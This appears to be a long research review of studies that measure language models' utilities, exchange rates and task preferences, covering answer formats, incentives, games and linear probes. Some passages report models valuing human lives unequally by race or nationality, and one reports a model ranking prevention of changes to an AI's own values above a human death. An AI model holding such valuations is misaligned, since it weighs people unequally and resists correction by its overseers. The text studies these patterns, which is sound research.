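The drift in the programming logs also looks less negligible in terms of exchange rates. If the slopes are per stage, the steepest one, 0.07, produces a shift of about 0.6 from the first stage to the tenth. That is small compared with the gap between a kayak and an asteroid impact, but a shift of that size between two countries' offsets would more than triple the exchange rate at a slope of 0.5.

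The fitting procedure adds some error of its own. Nostalgebraist noticed fits that ranked $600,000 above $800,000, which he attributed to estimation noise. Mazeika recalled that utilities from the reduced set of questions correlate at 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities from asking about every pair. Errors of that size matter little for telling good outcomes from terrible ones but more for estimating an exchange rate, although fitting a curve through several quantities averages some of them out.

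### Measurements on newer models

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the utility experiment on five newer models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the options the same, but had the model choose between them while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times per task.

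The 50 outcomes stayed in roughly the same order across tasks, with rankings correlating at 0.96 on average between any two tasks. But the correlation is high mostly because the outcomes differ so much, ranging from nuclear war to receiving a dollar. If 96% of the variance in utilities were between domains such as money and human life, shuffling the utilities within each domain would still leave a correlation of 0.96 with the originals. The rankings within domains changed between tasks. For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the outcomes about human life correlated at 0.80 between tasks on average, and at only 0.42 for the two tasks that differed most.

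Some of these changes affect conclusions people might draw about safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47 across the five tasks. To get this figure, they divided the highest rate for each pair of outcomes by the lowest, found the median for each model and averaged the five medians. The monetary value of a life varied by a factor of 1.89. They calculate an exchange rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by the other's, without the curve over quantities used in the 2025 study. When the utility in the denominator is near zero,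 small changes in it change the ratio greatly, which may explain why the shift exceeds a factor of 20 for a tenth of the pairs in four of the five models.

Noise alone would also produce a gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates, so to judge the 2.47, we would need the same figure for five repetitions of one task. Trhlik and colleagues did control for noise, but in a separate experiment, where models compared countries on traits such as "better vibes" or life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, paraphrasing the question made a statistically significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons, changing the temperature in 8 of 150, and changing the task in 22 of 60. About 5% would be significant by chance, so paraphrasing had little effect there, and changing the task had a much larger one. The paraphrasing result agrees with the 2025 checks.

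The model's own values may not have changed, though. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the tasks alter the model's preferences or its predictions of what the user expects. Their results make it less likely that reasoning brings models to one fixed set of values, which is one hopeful reading of Mazeika's comment. The models reasoned before every choice, and their utilities still differed from task to task.

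Another blogger, Arctotherium, measured exchange rates for newer models with a method close to the original one. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued lives about equally across race and sex. GPT-5 valued most racial groups nearly equally but valued a white life at about a twentieth of the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed differences among all the groups. So some models newer than GPT-4o still have large unequal rates, at least under this kind of question. It is unclear whether the inequalities would shrink if the question stated what is given up, since these figures don't include that comparison.

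Arctotherium found that, among several immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least. As a reader pointed out, both phrases describe the same people. The utility seems to depend on the label's tone, or on what the label suggests about the person asking, at least as much as on the people it refers to.

### What a probe could inherit

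We can reasonably expect a probe trained under one wording to find the same broad order of utilities under another, because that order stayed much the same after translation, typing errors, new labels and, in newer models, a change of task. The finer order within a domain is less reliable. Exchange rates are even less reliable, because a small shift in utility changes them several-fold. A probe that perfectly reproduced GPT-4o's original utilities would still give the wrong exchange rate between US and Japanese lives once the question stated the cost.

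Because the broad order is stable, most rewordings are also a poor test of whether a probe follows the model's current preferences. The utility-correlation baseline between two of the tasks in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment is about 0.96, which leaves a probe almost no room to beat it. For the outcomes about human life in Qwen3-30B, the baseline between the two most different tasks is 0.42, which leaves much more room. Trhlik and colleagues have released the fitted utilities, and Qwen3-30B is an open-weight model, so other researchers could compare a probe with this baseline. There are only 50 outcomes, so they would need to train the probe on a larger set first.

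## Do the utilities hold when the model may abstain, or must act?

Most of the utilities discussed so far come from questions that force the model to choose between two options, and nothing happens as a result of its choice. Researchers can add an answer such as "no preference" to see whether the model still picks one option over the other when it doesn't have to. They can also give the model a task and check whether it tries harder for outcomes with higher utilities.

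### Adding "no preference" to the answers

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, researchers at MIT asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment of Mazeika and colleagues. The model answered either on a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle, or on a four-point scale without the middle option. The researchers asked about every pair three times in each order, for 330 ratings per scale, and averaged the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each country.

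On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. On the four-point scale, the scores differed, producing a ranking. The researchers conclude that such answers are largely a product of the format and don't reveal a stable internal preference. Every question compared one life with one life, so the scores aren't exchange rates. But if a model values single lives equally across countries, the exchange rate at one life must be 1.

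Forced choice may still let a model express indifference, though. Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects, such as answering "A" whichever option comes first, as indifference. In comparisons where neither option reached 70% of the answers, GPT-4o often favoured "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders counts this pattern as a tie, so if their interpretation is right, leaving out the neutral option loses nothing.

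On the four-point scale, as on the five-point one, a model that always answered "Somewhat prefer Option A" would give every country a score of 0.50 after averaging over both orders. GPT-4o's scores differed between countries, which suggests that its answers followed the countries and not the letters. Small differences could still arise if the model picked at random between the two middle answers, because each country's score, an average of 60 ratings, would typically differ from 0.50 by about 0.02. But random picking wouldn't explain why Mazeika got nearly identical exchange rates when he repeated the original experiment.

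Averaging over both orders removes a habit of picking one letter but keeps any leaning towards one option. Suppose a model chooses x in all ten questions that list x first, mostly out of habit, and in four of the ten that list x second. Its choice probability for x is 14/20, or 0.7. With variances of 0.5 each, the fitted utilities differ by 0.52, which at a slope of 0.5 gives an exchange rate of almost 3. The same model might answer "No preference" all 20 times if it could. The order-effects analysis therefore shows that a letter habit needn't spoil the utilities, but it can't show that the model would express a preference wherever they differ.

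One set of utilities could still underlie both formats. Suppose the model draws a value for each option, as in the Thurstonian model, and answers "no preference" whenever the two values differ by less than a margin δ. If d is the difference between the mean utilities and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the draws, then

P(no preference) = Φ( (δ − d) / s ) − Φ( (−δ − d) / s )

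With d = 0.52, s = 1 and a margin of 1, the model would answer "no preference" 62% of the time. GPT-4o gave that answer every time, and even reaching 99% requires a margin of about 2.9, which is very wide for utilities that run from about −3 to 3. With that margin, the model would answer "no preference" 82% of the time on a pair with a gap of 2, even though it picks the better option in such a pair 98% of the time when forced to choose.

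It seems more likely that GPT-4o applies a norm about nationality when the scale allows a neutral answer. The MIT researchers used this scale only for countries, so their result can't confirm this. Testing other pairs on the same scale, such as one life against ten or a kayak against a mug, would show whether the model also chooses the middle when no such norm applies.

Even then, people could disagree about which format shows the model's values. Mazeika and colleagues trust the pattern in a model's forced choices over its denials of having preferences, and "No preference" could be a denial the model learned in training. The leaning in forced choices could equally be a by-product of having to answer that influences nothing else the model does. Evidence of how the model acts could settle this, but more questionnaires won't.

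The answer format also matters for a utility probe because the probe scores items one at a time, while its labels come from comparisons. In another experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation*, five models judged job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models either compared two letters or rated each one separately. The two formats gave clearly different results for three of the six contrasts (p < 0.01), and the separate ratings tended to cluster around neutral. Comparisons can apparently bring out differences that barely show in separate ratings.

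### Indifferent or undecided

A model may avoid choosing because it values two options equally, or because it has no settled ranking of them. Adding a small bonus to one option can help distinguish these cases. Someone who values $3,000 and a car exactly equally should take $3,001 over the car, while someone who can't rank them may still be unable to choose. Mazeika and colleagues changed the sum to $10,000 or $1,000, which is too large a step for this test. The difference matters because a utility scale can't represent "undecided", since two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

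In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing an option. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model to compare two values in the abstract. To measure revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions that serve different values. "Revealed" here refers to a choice in a described situation, which the model doesn't carry out.

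Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers about stated preferences. In the dilemmas, Meta's Llama models mostly still chose an action, while versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model almost never did. The researchers ranked the 16 values separately from the stated and the revealed preferences, leaving out all neutral answers, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. The result depended heavily on which answers they had allowed:

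| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings | Does it rise with capability? (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | No (−0.20, p = 0.47) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Mostly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | Yes (0.58, p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | No (−0.04, p = 0.88) |

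The last column gives the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model capability. The positive result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the Pearson correlation on the same data is 0.42 (p = 0.11).

The first two rows differ only in the stated ranking. The second row's ranking uses only comparisons in which the model chose an option instead of abstaining, and it agrees better with the model's choices in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to the removal of weak preferences. If they are right, large gaps between fitted utilities should carry over to new situations better than small ones, and forced choice mixes the two.

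The last row is harder to interpret. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and if a model gives neutral answers to 90% of them, only 12 pairs remain, fewer than the minimum of 15 needed to link all 16 values into a single ranking. There are more dilemmas than pairs, but a model that almost never chooses an action still leaves few choices to rank. Rankings from so few answers are mostly noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero whatever the model values. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the neutral answers affects their results. They interpret the low correlations as a sign that many models have no clean ordering of values in concrete situations. This is plausible, since whether truthfulness should outweigh privacy depends on the case, and if a model's ordering changes from case to case, a single utility per value can't describe it.

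They also repeated the dilemmas with each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt, the instructions given to it before a conversation. This didn't reliably align the choices with the ranking, and for the Claude models it consistently lowered the correlation.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found a similar mismatch between the general principles a model endorses and its concrete choices. They too use "revealed" for answers to written scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten paraphrases, and compared how often the model endorsed a principle with how often its forced choices in concrete versions followed that principle. The two rates differed by 0.371 on average for GPT-4.1 and by 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the prompts required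 a choice.

Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would steer a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but would not steer into two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues say the last answer departs from the stated principle, yet someone who requires at least three lives saved for each life lost would give all three answers. Another general question is whether people put attractiveness before money when they choose a partner, which is about people's preferences rather than the model's.

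The averages also include sampling noise, because absolute differences can't cancel out. For example, two sets of ten coin tosses differ by about 0.18 on average in their share of heads. But noise is a poor explanation for the largest difference, which came from a question about risk where GPT-4.1's choices reversed completely.

### Naming a favourite in free text

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities predict a model's free-form answers. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and counted how often it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This rate correlated with MMLU scores at 0.87, and the researchers conclude that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

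The paper gives no chance level, which depends on the number of options. Guessing would score 50% with two paintings and 10% with ten. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.6%, so chance is probably no higher than that. Fame could also explain some of the agreement, since a model might choose the best-known painting in pairs and also name it when answering freely.

Still, the utilities seem to carry over from letter answers to free text to some degree. After Mazeika and colleagues retrained the Llama model to match the simulated citizens' assembly, it scored 30.0%, not far below its original rate. If that score uses the new utilities, the free-text answers may have changed along with the letter answers, though the same options could have been favourites before and after. In either case, the model only names a painting, without giving anything up or doing any work to save it.

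### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a more demanding test, in which the model's work determines whether an outcome happens. The researchers first fitted utilities to forced choices by seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The choices covered four domains: people of different religions, animals of different species, people of different countries, and US policies. On held-out pairs, the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices on average (range 88.9% to 100%). Saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

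The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome, with one outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the promise. They read each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

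There were 8,400 such pairs, and the judges decided 3,865 of them. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided pairs, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to make sure that the tasks left room for better work and that the judges could recognise it:

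| Entry whose win rate is shown | Compared with | Win rate, ties left out | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility reward | Low-utility reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Prompt urging the model to do its best | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" essayist, translator, etc. | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful consequence if the entry wins | No stated consequence | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

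The models could therefore do better work when the prompt told them to, and the judges noticed the difference. High-utility rewards also didn't beat the ordinary prompt from the second row, so the models weren't already doing their best for any reward. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Smaller checks on maths, coding and general-knowledge tests also found no reliable advantage.

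The researchers explain that forced choices measure how a model ranks outcomes but don't identify desires that motivate it. They argue that an objectionable ranking, such as one that places some nationalities above others, is therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The interval in the first row rules out an effect close to that of direct urging, but is consistent with a small one, with a win rate of up to about 53.6%.

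Another possible explanation is that models have real preferences about outcomes but don't let them affect their translations, because developers train assistants to do good work for anyone who asks. The harmful consequences did lower the quality of the work, even after the researchers removed refusals, which suggests that any such separation is incomplete. But developers have probably trained models to oppose those consequences. In three of the four domains, by contrast, the less preferred reward was still a good outcome, such as saving one person instead of 1,000. The policy domain included rewards that the models ranked very low, such as a national ban on abortion, but larger gaps in utility made no significant difference there either.

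Each writing prompt also mentioned only one outcome, whereas a forced choice shows the model both at once. A model that ranks two outcomes when they appear together may not react differently to them when they appear separately, much as the separate ratings of cover letters stayed closer to neutral. To keep the comparison and still measure work, a prompt could offer two entries, each with its own reward, and let the model decide how to divide its effort between them.

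Preferences may also guide only some actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Slama et al., 2026) reports that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice and refusals are choices between options, like the questions that produce the utilities, whereas quality of work is a matter of degree.

### Choices in games

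Games test choices that have consequences for the player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared how three models answered economic choice questions with how they played three games. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The questions came from ten established instruments and five new ones. Some asked a model to divide tokens between itself and another person, or to give up money for an environmental benefit.

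In the games, the model had ten tokens per round, and the prompt described its partner's strategy. The model decided how many to contribute to a common good, put towards preventing a shared loss, or spend on extracting a shared resource. Its decisions affected its own payoff, the partner's payoff and an environmental score.

Instead of giving every item its own number, Abels and colleagues use a formula that assigns a utility to any result. Apart from a constant factor, it is

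U = θm[(1 − θa)X + θaY] − θeq|X − Y| + θenvE

X is the model's payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The model gives weights θm, θeq and θenv to money, equality and the environment, and θa is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. The researchers estimate these weights together with parameters for random errors and short-sighted planning, so that they don't mistake every poor move for a selfish preference.

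When the models had no instructions about what to value, the θa estimated from the choice questions was about one half for all three, which means equal concern for both players' payoffs. In every game, θa was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. The difference in θa can reverse a decision. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player, a net loss of 0.4, and gives the partner 0.8. If only money matters, a model with θa = 0.5 should contribute all its tokens, and one with θa = 0 should contribute none.

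Difficulty with planning ahead can't fully explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the weights from the questions to predict moves in the last round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted, in all three games.

Moves in one game predicted moves in another better than answers to the questions did. The researchers gave the language models instructions that set different priorities, and compared the weights they estimated in each setting. For money and the environment, the weights from one game generally tracked those from another game more closely than the weights from the questions did. A complete model fitted to one game, including its error parameters, predicted choices in the others fairly well. In most cases, it was at least as accurate as a benchmark that used the instructed priorities and assumed perfect play.

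Some of this advantage may arise because the games share the token endowment, the scripted partner and much of the prompt. Some of the questions also involve real causes, such as retiring European emission permits, while the games report an abstract environmental score. A model's choices could depend on emissions but not on the score, even if its values stayed the same. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so the size of the gap may depend on the wording.

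### What the labels of a probe cover

A probe trained on forced-choice utilities learns from labels that mix firm preferences with slight leanings. Many of the leanings disappear from the model's answers once it may answer "no preference". In the extreme case of GPT-4o's country ratings, every country would have the same label and a probe would have nothing to predict. If a model abstains only sometimes, researchers could check whether it abstains more often when the probe's scores for two items are close. They would also need to report how many pairs remain after excluding neutral answers. Those pairs probably contain the firmest preferences, so pairwise accuracy could rise even if the probe is no better.

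Whether a probe predicts the model's actions requires a separate test. In the competition experiment, a probe that reproduced the fitted utilities perfectly would have picked the better entry in only about 51% of the decided pairs. The labels of Gilg and colleagues come from a setting closer to action, because the model carries out the task it chooses, but they record only the choice. Researchers would have to grade the finished work to find out whether the probe's score also predicts how well the model does the task.

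## Does a probe trained on some topics predict choices on others?

If a probe has learned only that a model likes maths and dislikes harmful requests, it should fail on a topic missing from its training data. Gilg and colleagues test this by training probes on all topics but one and applying them to the missing one. The probes lose little accuracy in Gemma-3-27B and somewhat more in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. How much we can learn about preferences from this depends on how different the topics are and how well a probe can predict choices from the text alone.

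### Six thousand tasks

The 6,000 tasks come from five public datasets. WildChat contains real requests to ChatGPT, Alpaca contains short instructions, and MATH contains competition problems. BailBench contains requests that models tend to refuse, and STRESS-TEST contains requests that bring values into conflict. The model begins its answer with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then completes that task. Gemma's clearest favourites include a comic story set in the world of the TV series *Outlander*, and its clearest dislikes include bribing employees to leak secrets and faking videos of satisfied customers.

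These preferences are fairly stable. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* measured utilities for 10,000 tasks with about 15 comparisons per task, and three repetitions gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. If the errors in each round are independent and equally large, a probe that predicted the true utilities perfectly would correlate with the measured ones at √0.94, or about 0.97, so measurement noise does not prevent a probe from scoring well.

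Gilg and colleagues test their probes on tasks that were not used for training, which rules out the memorising that could have inflated the 2025 results. They also take the test utilities from a separate round of comparisons, which matters because errors spread within a round. If one maths problem is rated too high by chance, tasks that beat it move up too. Many of those may also be maths problems, since the procedure favours pairs with similar utilities, so a group of similar tasks can end up overrated. If that group were split between the training and test sets, with utilities from the same round, the probe would get credit for learning the error. A new round has different random errors, so learning those from the first round no longer improves the test result.

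### Leaving out one topic

Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as maths, coding and fiction. For each topic, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the other 13 and predicted the utilities of the tasks in the missing one. They then pooled the predictions for all topics and computed a single correlation:

| Model | New tasks, all topics in training | Tasks from left-out topics |
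|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a linear prediction explains. Leaving the test topic out of training lowers this share by about 5 percentage points for the Gemma probe (from 75% to 70%) and about 13 for the Qwen probe (from 89% to 76%). So the Qwen probe's score on new tasks, though higher, depends more on training examples from the same topic than the Gemma probe's does.

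We can also translate the correlations into pairs. If predicted and fitted utilities are jointly normal and correlate at r, the share of random pairs that both put in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula gives 83% for Gemma on new tasks and 81% on left-out topics, and 89% and 84% for Qwen. A probe will usually predict a smaller share of the model's actual choices. In the earlier write-up it predicted 77%, while the formula gives 83%.

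A probe's pooled correlation depends on how well it predicts each topic's average utility as well as how well it ranks the tasks within each topic. If differences between topics made up 70% of the variance in utilities, a probe that predicted every average exactly, but couldn't rank the tasks within any topic, would have a pooled correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84. Predicting the average of an unseen topic is still an achievement, since a probe trained without harmful requests, for example, has to place them low. But to know how well a probe predicts which of two maths problems the model will choose, we need the correlation within topics. Gilg and colleagues plot an average of these within-topic correlations for another experiment, but don't give the values.

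The topics also overlap. Security and legal questions, attempts to manipulate the model, and sensitive creative writing each have their own topic, so a probe trained without the "harmful requests" topic still learns from many tasks that the model might refuse. Some topics share a prompt template. Requests that begin "give me a response to", followed by a quoted passage, appear under both content generation and persuasive writing. The labels are imperfect too. Gemini 3 Flash's classifications matched Claude's main label in 88.2% of the 2,822 cases that the researchers compared. A stricter test would leave out all the safety-related topics at once, or maths and coding together.

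Even so, a probe can do well on new tasks from familiar topics but poorly on left-out topics. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations, removed the component of the activations along the probe's direction, and trained a second probe on what remained. They repeated this several times. On new tasks from familiar topics, the later probes did almost as well as the first. On left-out topics, the correlation collapsed as soon as the first direction was removed. The researchers conclude that the later directions contain information that is predictive only within particular topics.

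Part of the collapse may result from the procedure. If the researchers trained the first probe on every topic, including the one they later left out, it would already have captured most of what the topics have in common. Still, the experiment shows that a high score on familiar topics is weak evidence of transfer, because several directions in Gemma's activations would score high on those topics and most of them fail on a topic left out of training.

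### Leaving out one dataset

Leaving a topic out of training doesn't remove differences in style between datasets. MATH problems use competition notation, and many harmful requests begin with "How do I". Since Gemma tends to choose maths problems and avoid harmful requests, a probe could use these features as a shortcut to predict its choices.

Gilg and colleagues therefore refitted the probe five times, leaving out a different dataset each time, and compared the probe directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines ranged from 0.705 to 0.959, or angles of about 45 to 16 degrees. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.01 from zero, so no single dataset determines the direction.

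But we would expect some similarity anyway, because each refit uses a subset of the original tasks. Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether two probes make similar predictions. Gilg and colleagues note, when comparing probes for different personas, that two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still read equivalent information. The direct test would be to train a probe without MATH and measure how well it predicts the utilities of MATH problems. Gilg and colleagues report no such score for any of the datasets, so the evidence for transfer between datasets is weaker than for transfer between topics.

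### How much does the text explain?

A probe might do well on a new topic because the text of a task shows how much an assistant would like it. Most people could guess that a chatbot would rather write a story than help with a bribe. The text-encoder baseline measures how well the task text alone predicts the model's choices.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* compared probes on three sources of information about the same tasks. The probe on the finished Gemma model reached a correlation of 0.82 across topics (about 67% of the variance). The probe on the base model, which is Gemma before the training that turns it into an assistant, reached 0.63 (about 40%), and the probe on the output of a text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, reached 0.35 (about 12%).

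The text matters more than the last figure suggests, because this encoder has only 22 million parameters, against Gemma's 27 billion. A reader objected that the comparison was unfair and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In a follow-up test, this larger encoder came close to the base model, with a similar pattern across topics. So most of the gap between 0.35 and 0.63 was due to the weakness of the small encoder.

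In the later paper, Gilg and colleagues use the 8-billion-parameter encoder throughout. Their probes beat it on both correlation and pairwise accuracy for Gemma and Qwen, and the lead grows when they leave a topic out of training. The encoder's scores appear only in a chart. We would expect the lead to grow if the encoder relied more on the topic and the probes more on something that topics share.

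For some distinctions, though, the text alone is enough. When the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same subjects, the encoder separated the two groups better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message. They acknowledge that the encoder may pick up some evaluative structure, since they trained its probe on the same utilities and ordinary language is full of evaluations. In Gemma, probes at layer 2 of 62, where the model has done little processing, already reach a correlation of about 0.6 on new tasks, which also suggests that the text itself predicts some of the utilities.

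The lead over the encoder has at least two possible explanations. Gemma's activations may contain Gemma's own valuation of the task, or they may represent the task's content better than a smaller encoder does. Activations that distinguish easy competition problems from hard ones, or reflect the harmful purpose of a harmless-looking question, could help the probe predict choices even if Gemma doesn't value anything.

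A reader of the earlier write-up proposed separating these explanations by training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's choices. If Gemma's activations predict Gemma's utilities better than Qwen's activations do, and the reverse holds for Qwen's utilities, then better understanding can't be the whole explanation, because neither model's activations are better at predicting both sets of utilities. The author planned to try something like this with sufficiently different models. The result would be hard to interpret if the two models had similar preferences, so researchers could also restrict the test to tasks on which the models disagree.

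### What the base model already contains

The base model's score of 0.63 casts some doubt on the claim that the probe measures preferences, because the model's activations before any assistant training already predict much of what the finished assistant will choose, even on topics the probe wasn't trained on.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations. Base models may learn to represent what the character they are writing would value, and later training may reuse this ability for the assistant. Or they may learn descriptive features that correlate with value but don't influence any choice. The paper compares these features to a representation of "this action leads to food", which would correlate with what an animal wants without being a desire.

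I think the text encoder's strong performance makes the descriptive explanation more plausible, because the encoder comes close to the base model despite being trained to represent text rather than to play characters. The two explanations are compatible, however, since later training could turn descriptive features into features the assistant uses to choose.

The finished model's lead over the base model is largest for harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding. Developers concentrate on these areas when they train assistants, so the pattern is consistent with this training adding valuations. It is also consistent with training teaching the model to recognise requests it should refuse, which would help a probe even if the added features only described the requests.

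The two probes also read different tokens. The author used a marker at the start of the model's turn for the finished model and the last token of the prompt for the base model. Training as an assistant may cause a model to collect information about the whole request at such markers, and the author accepted that this could explain some of the finished model's lead. It might be fairer to average the activations over all the words of the task in both models, although in the later paper this average worked visibly worse than the markers for the finished Gemma.

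### Refusals in a third model

The earlier write-up also reports results from the same procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.915 on new tasks, compared with 0.864 for Gemma. The method therefore works on models from three developers.

The probe for GPT-OSS-120B did worse on safety-related topics. It predicted utilities on these topics better when its training data excluded them than when it included them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the problem were poor transfer.

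The author attributes this to refusals. The model refused in about 35% of cases for harmful requests, 34% for security and legal questions and 26% for attempts to manipulate it. The forced-choice format doesn't allow for refusals. If the researchers discard them, they have fewer comparisons, and they probably lose the most where both tasks are objectionable. They need those comparisons to tell which of two harmful requests the model dislikes more. If they count a refusal as a choice, they record a preference that the model never expressed. Both approaches make the utilities of these tasks less reliable, and a probe trained on them learns some of the error.

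This explanation is plausible but untested. Noisy training examples usually still help a little, so the noise would have to be large enough to outweigh that benefit. Researchers could check by giving less weight to tasks whose utilities are uncertain, or by measuring refusals separately. If the explanation is right, training on safety topics should then improve the probe's predictions on them. Until this is tested, low scores on these topics are hard to interpret, because both the probe and the utilities it predicts may be wrong.

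### From tasks to states of the world

Every item in these experiments, whatever its topic, is a request for the model to do something. Mazeika and colleagues instead used states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". A task may have low utility for a model because it is tedious or because the model has learned to refuse such requests, but neither reason applies to an outcome like receiving a parrot.

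No published study appears to have trained a probe on task choices and tested it on states of the world, or the other way round. Researchers could do this fairly simply by asking Gemma to compare the 500 outcomes, fitting utilities to its choices, and checking how well the existing task probe predicts them. They would again need the text encoder as a baseline, trained on the tasks and tested on the outcomes. Poor predictions from the probe would be hard to interpret, because a bare statement gives the model no request to answer, so its activations at the end of the message may differ from those after a task for reasons unrelated to value.

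The closest evidence is a direction that researchers found without fitting utilities to task choices. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found that activations from several kinds of judgment, including subjective preferences and fact-checking, share one dominant axis. They called it the Valence–Assent Axis because it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees with it. They think it probably arises during pretraining, because truth, value and agreement tend to go together in text. That would help explain why Gemma's base model already predicts some of the assistant's choices.

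If task utilities depend partly on such an axis, a probe trained on tasks should predict choices between states of the world better than chance. But it might do so by detecting approval in general. It would then be least useful where a model's preferences differ from what sounds good, as when the model values some people's lives more than others'.

An experiment on a maze task, a much narrower setting, gives another reason for caution. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Directions fitted on one encoding of the outcome worked well on another, so they did not depend on the surface form. But the readout varied with how the model had come to know the outcome, even when the outcome was the same. A task probe that worked on parrots and property rights could have the same flaw, so researchers would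 also need to describe the same outcome in several ways and check that its score stays the same.

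## Does the probe follow preferences that instructions and personas change?

Tests on left-out topics use the Assistant's usual preferences, but instructions and personas change those preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* and Gilg and colleagues trained probes on the Assistant's choices, kept the weights fixed, and then gave the model reasons to choose differently.

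### Telling the model what to like

The easiest test uses eight subjects that were new to the probe, such as cheese, cats, astronomy and rainy weather, with six tasks about each. One prompt tells Gemma that it is passionate about the subject, and another says that Gemma dislikes it. For each task, the author computed how much the prompt changed both Gemma's probability of choosing the task and the probe's score for it. The two changes correlated at 0.65 across all tasks and at 0.95 on tasks about the subject of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues report about the same figure as the latter for Gemma and Qwen.

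The 0.95 correlation is easy to reach because some prompts make a subject more attractive and others make it less attractive. If these prompts raise or lower the choice probability by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each average, then a score that rose by a fixed amount for every liked subject and fell by the same amount for every disliked one would correlate with the choices at 0.97. The result therefore shows that the probe's score changes in the right direction, but it is little evidence of whether the score changes by the right amount.

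The lower figure for all tasks has at least two possible causes. First, prompts about cheese barely affect most other tasks, so noise makes up more of the measured change. Second, choices depend on how tasks compare with each other, while the probe scores each task alone. If cheese tasks win more comparisons, other tasks must win fewer, even if the model values them as before.

The prompt names the subject, so the probe might be responding only to the match between "adore cheese" and a task about cheese, not to how much the model values the task.

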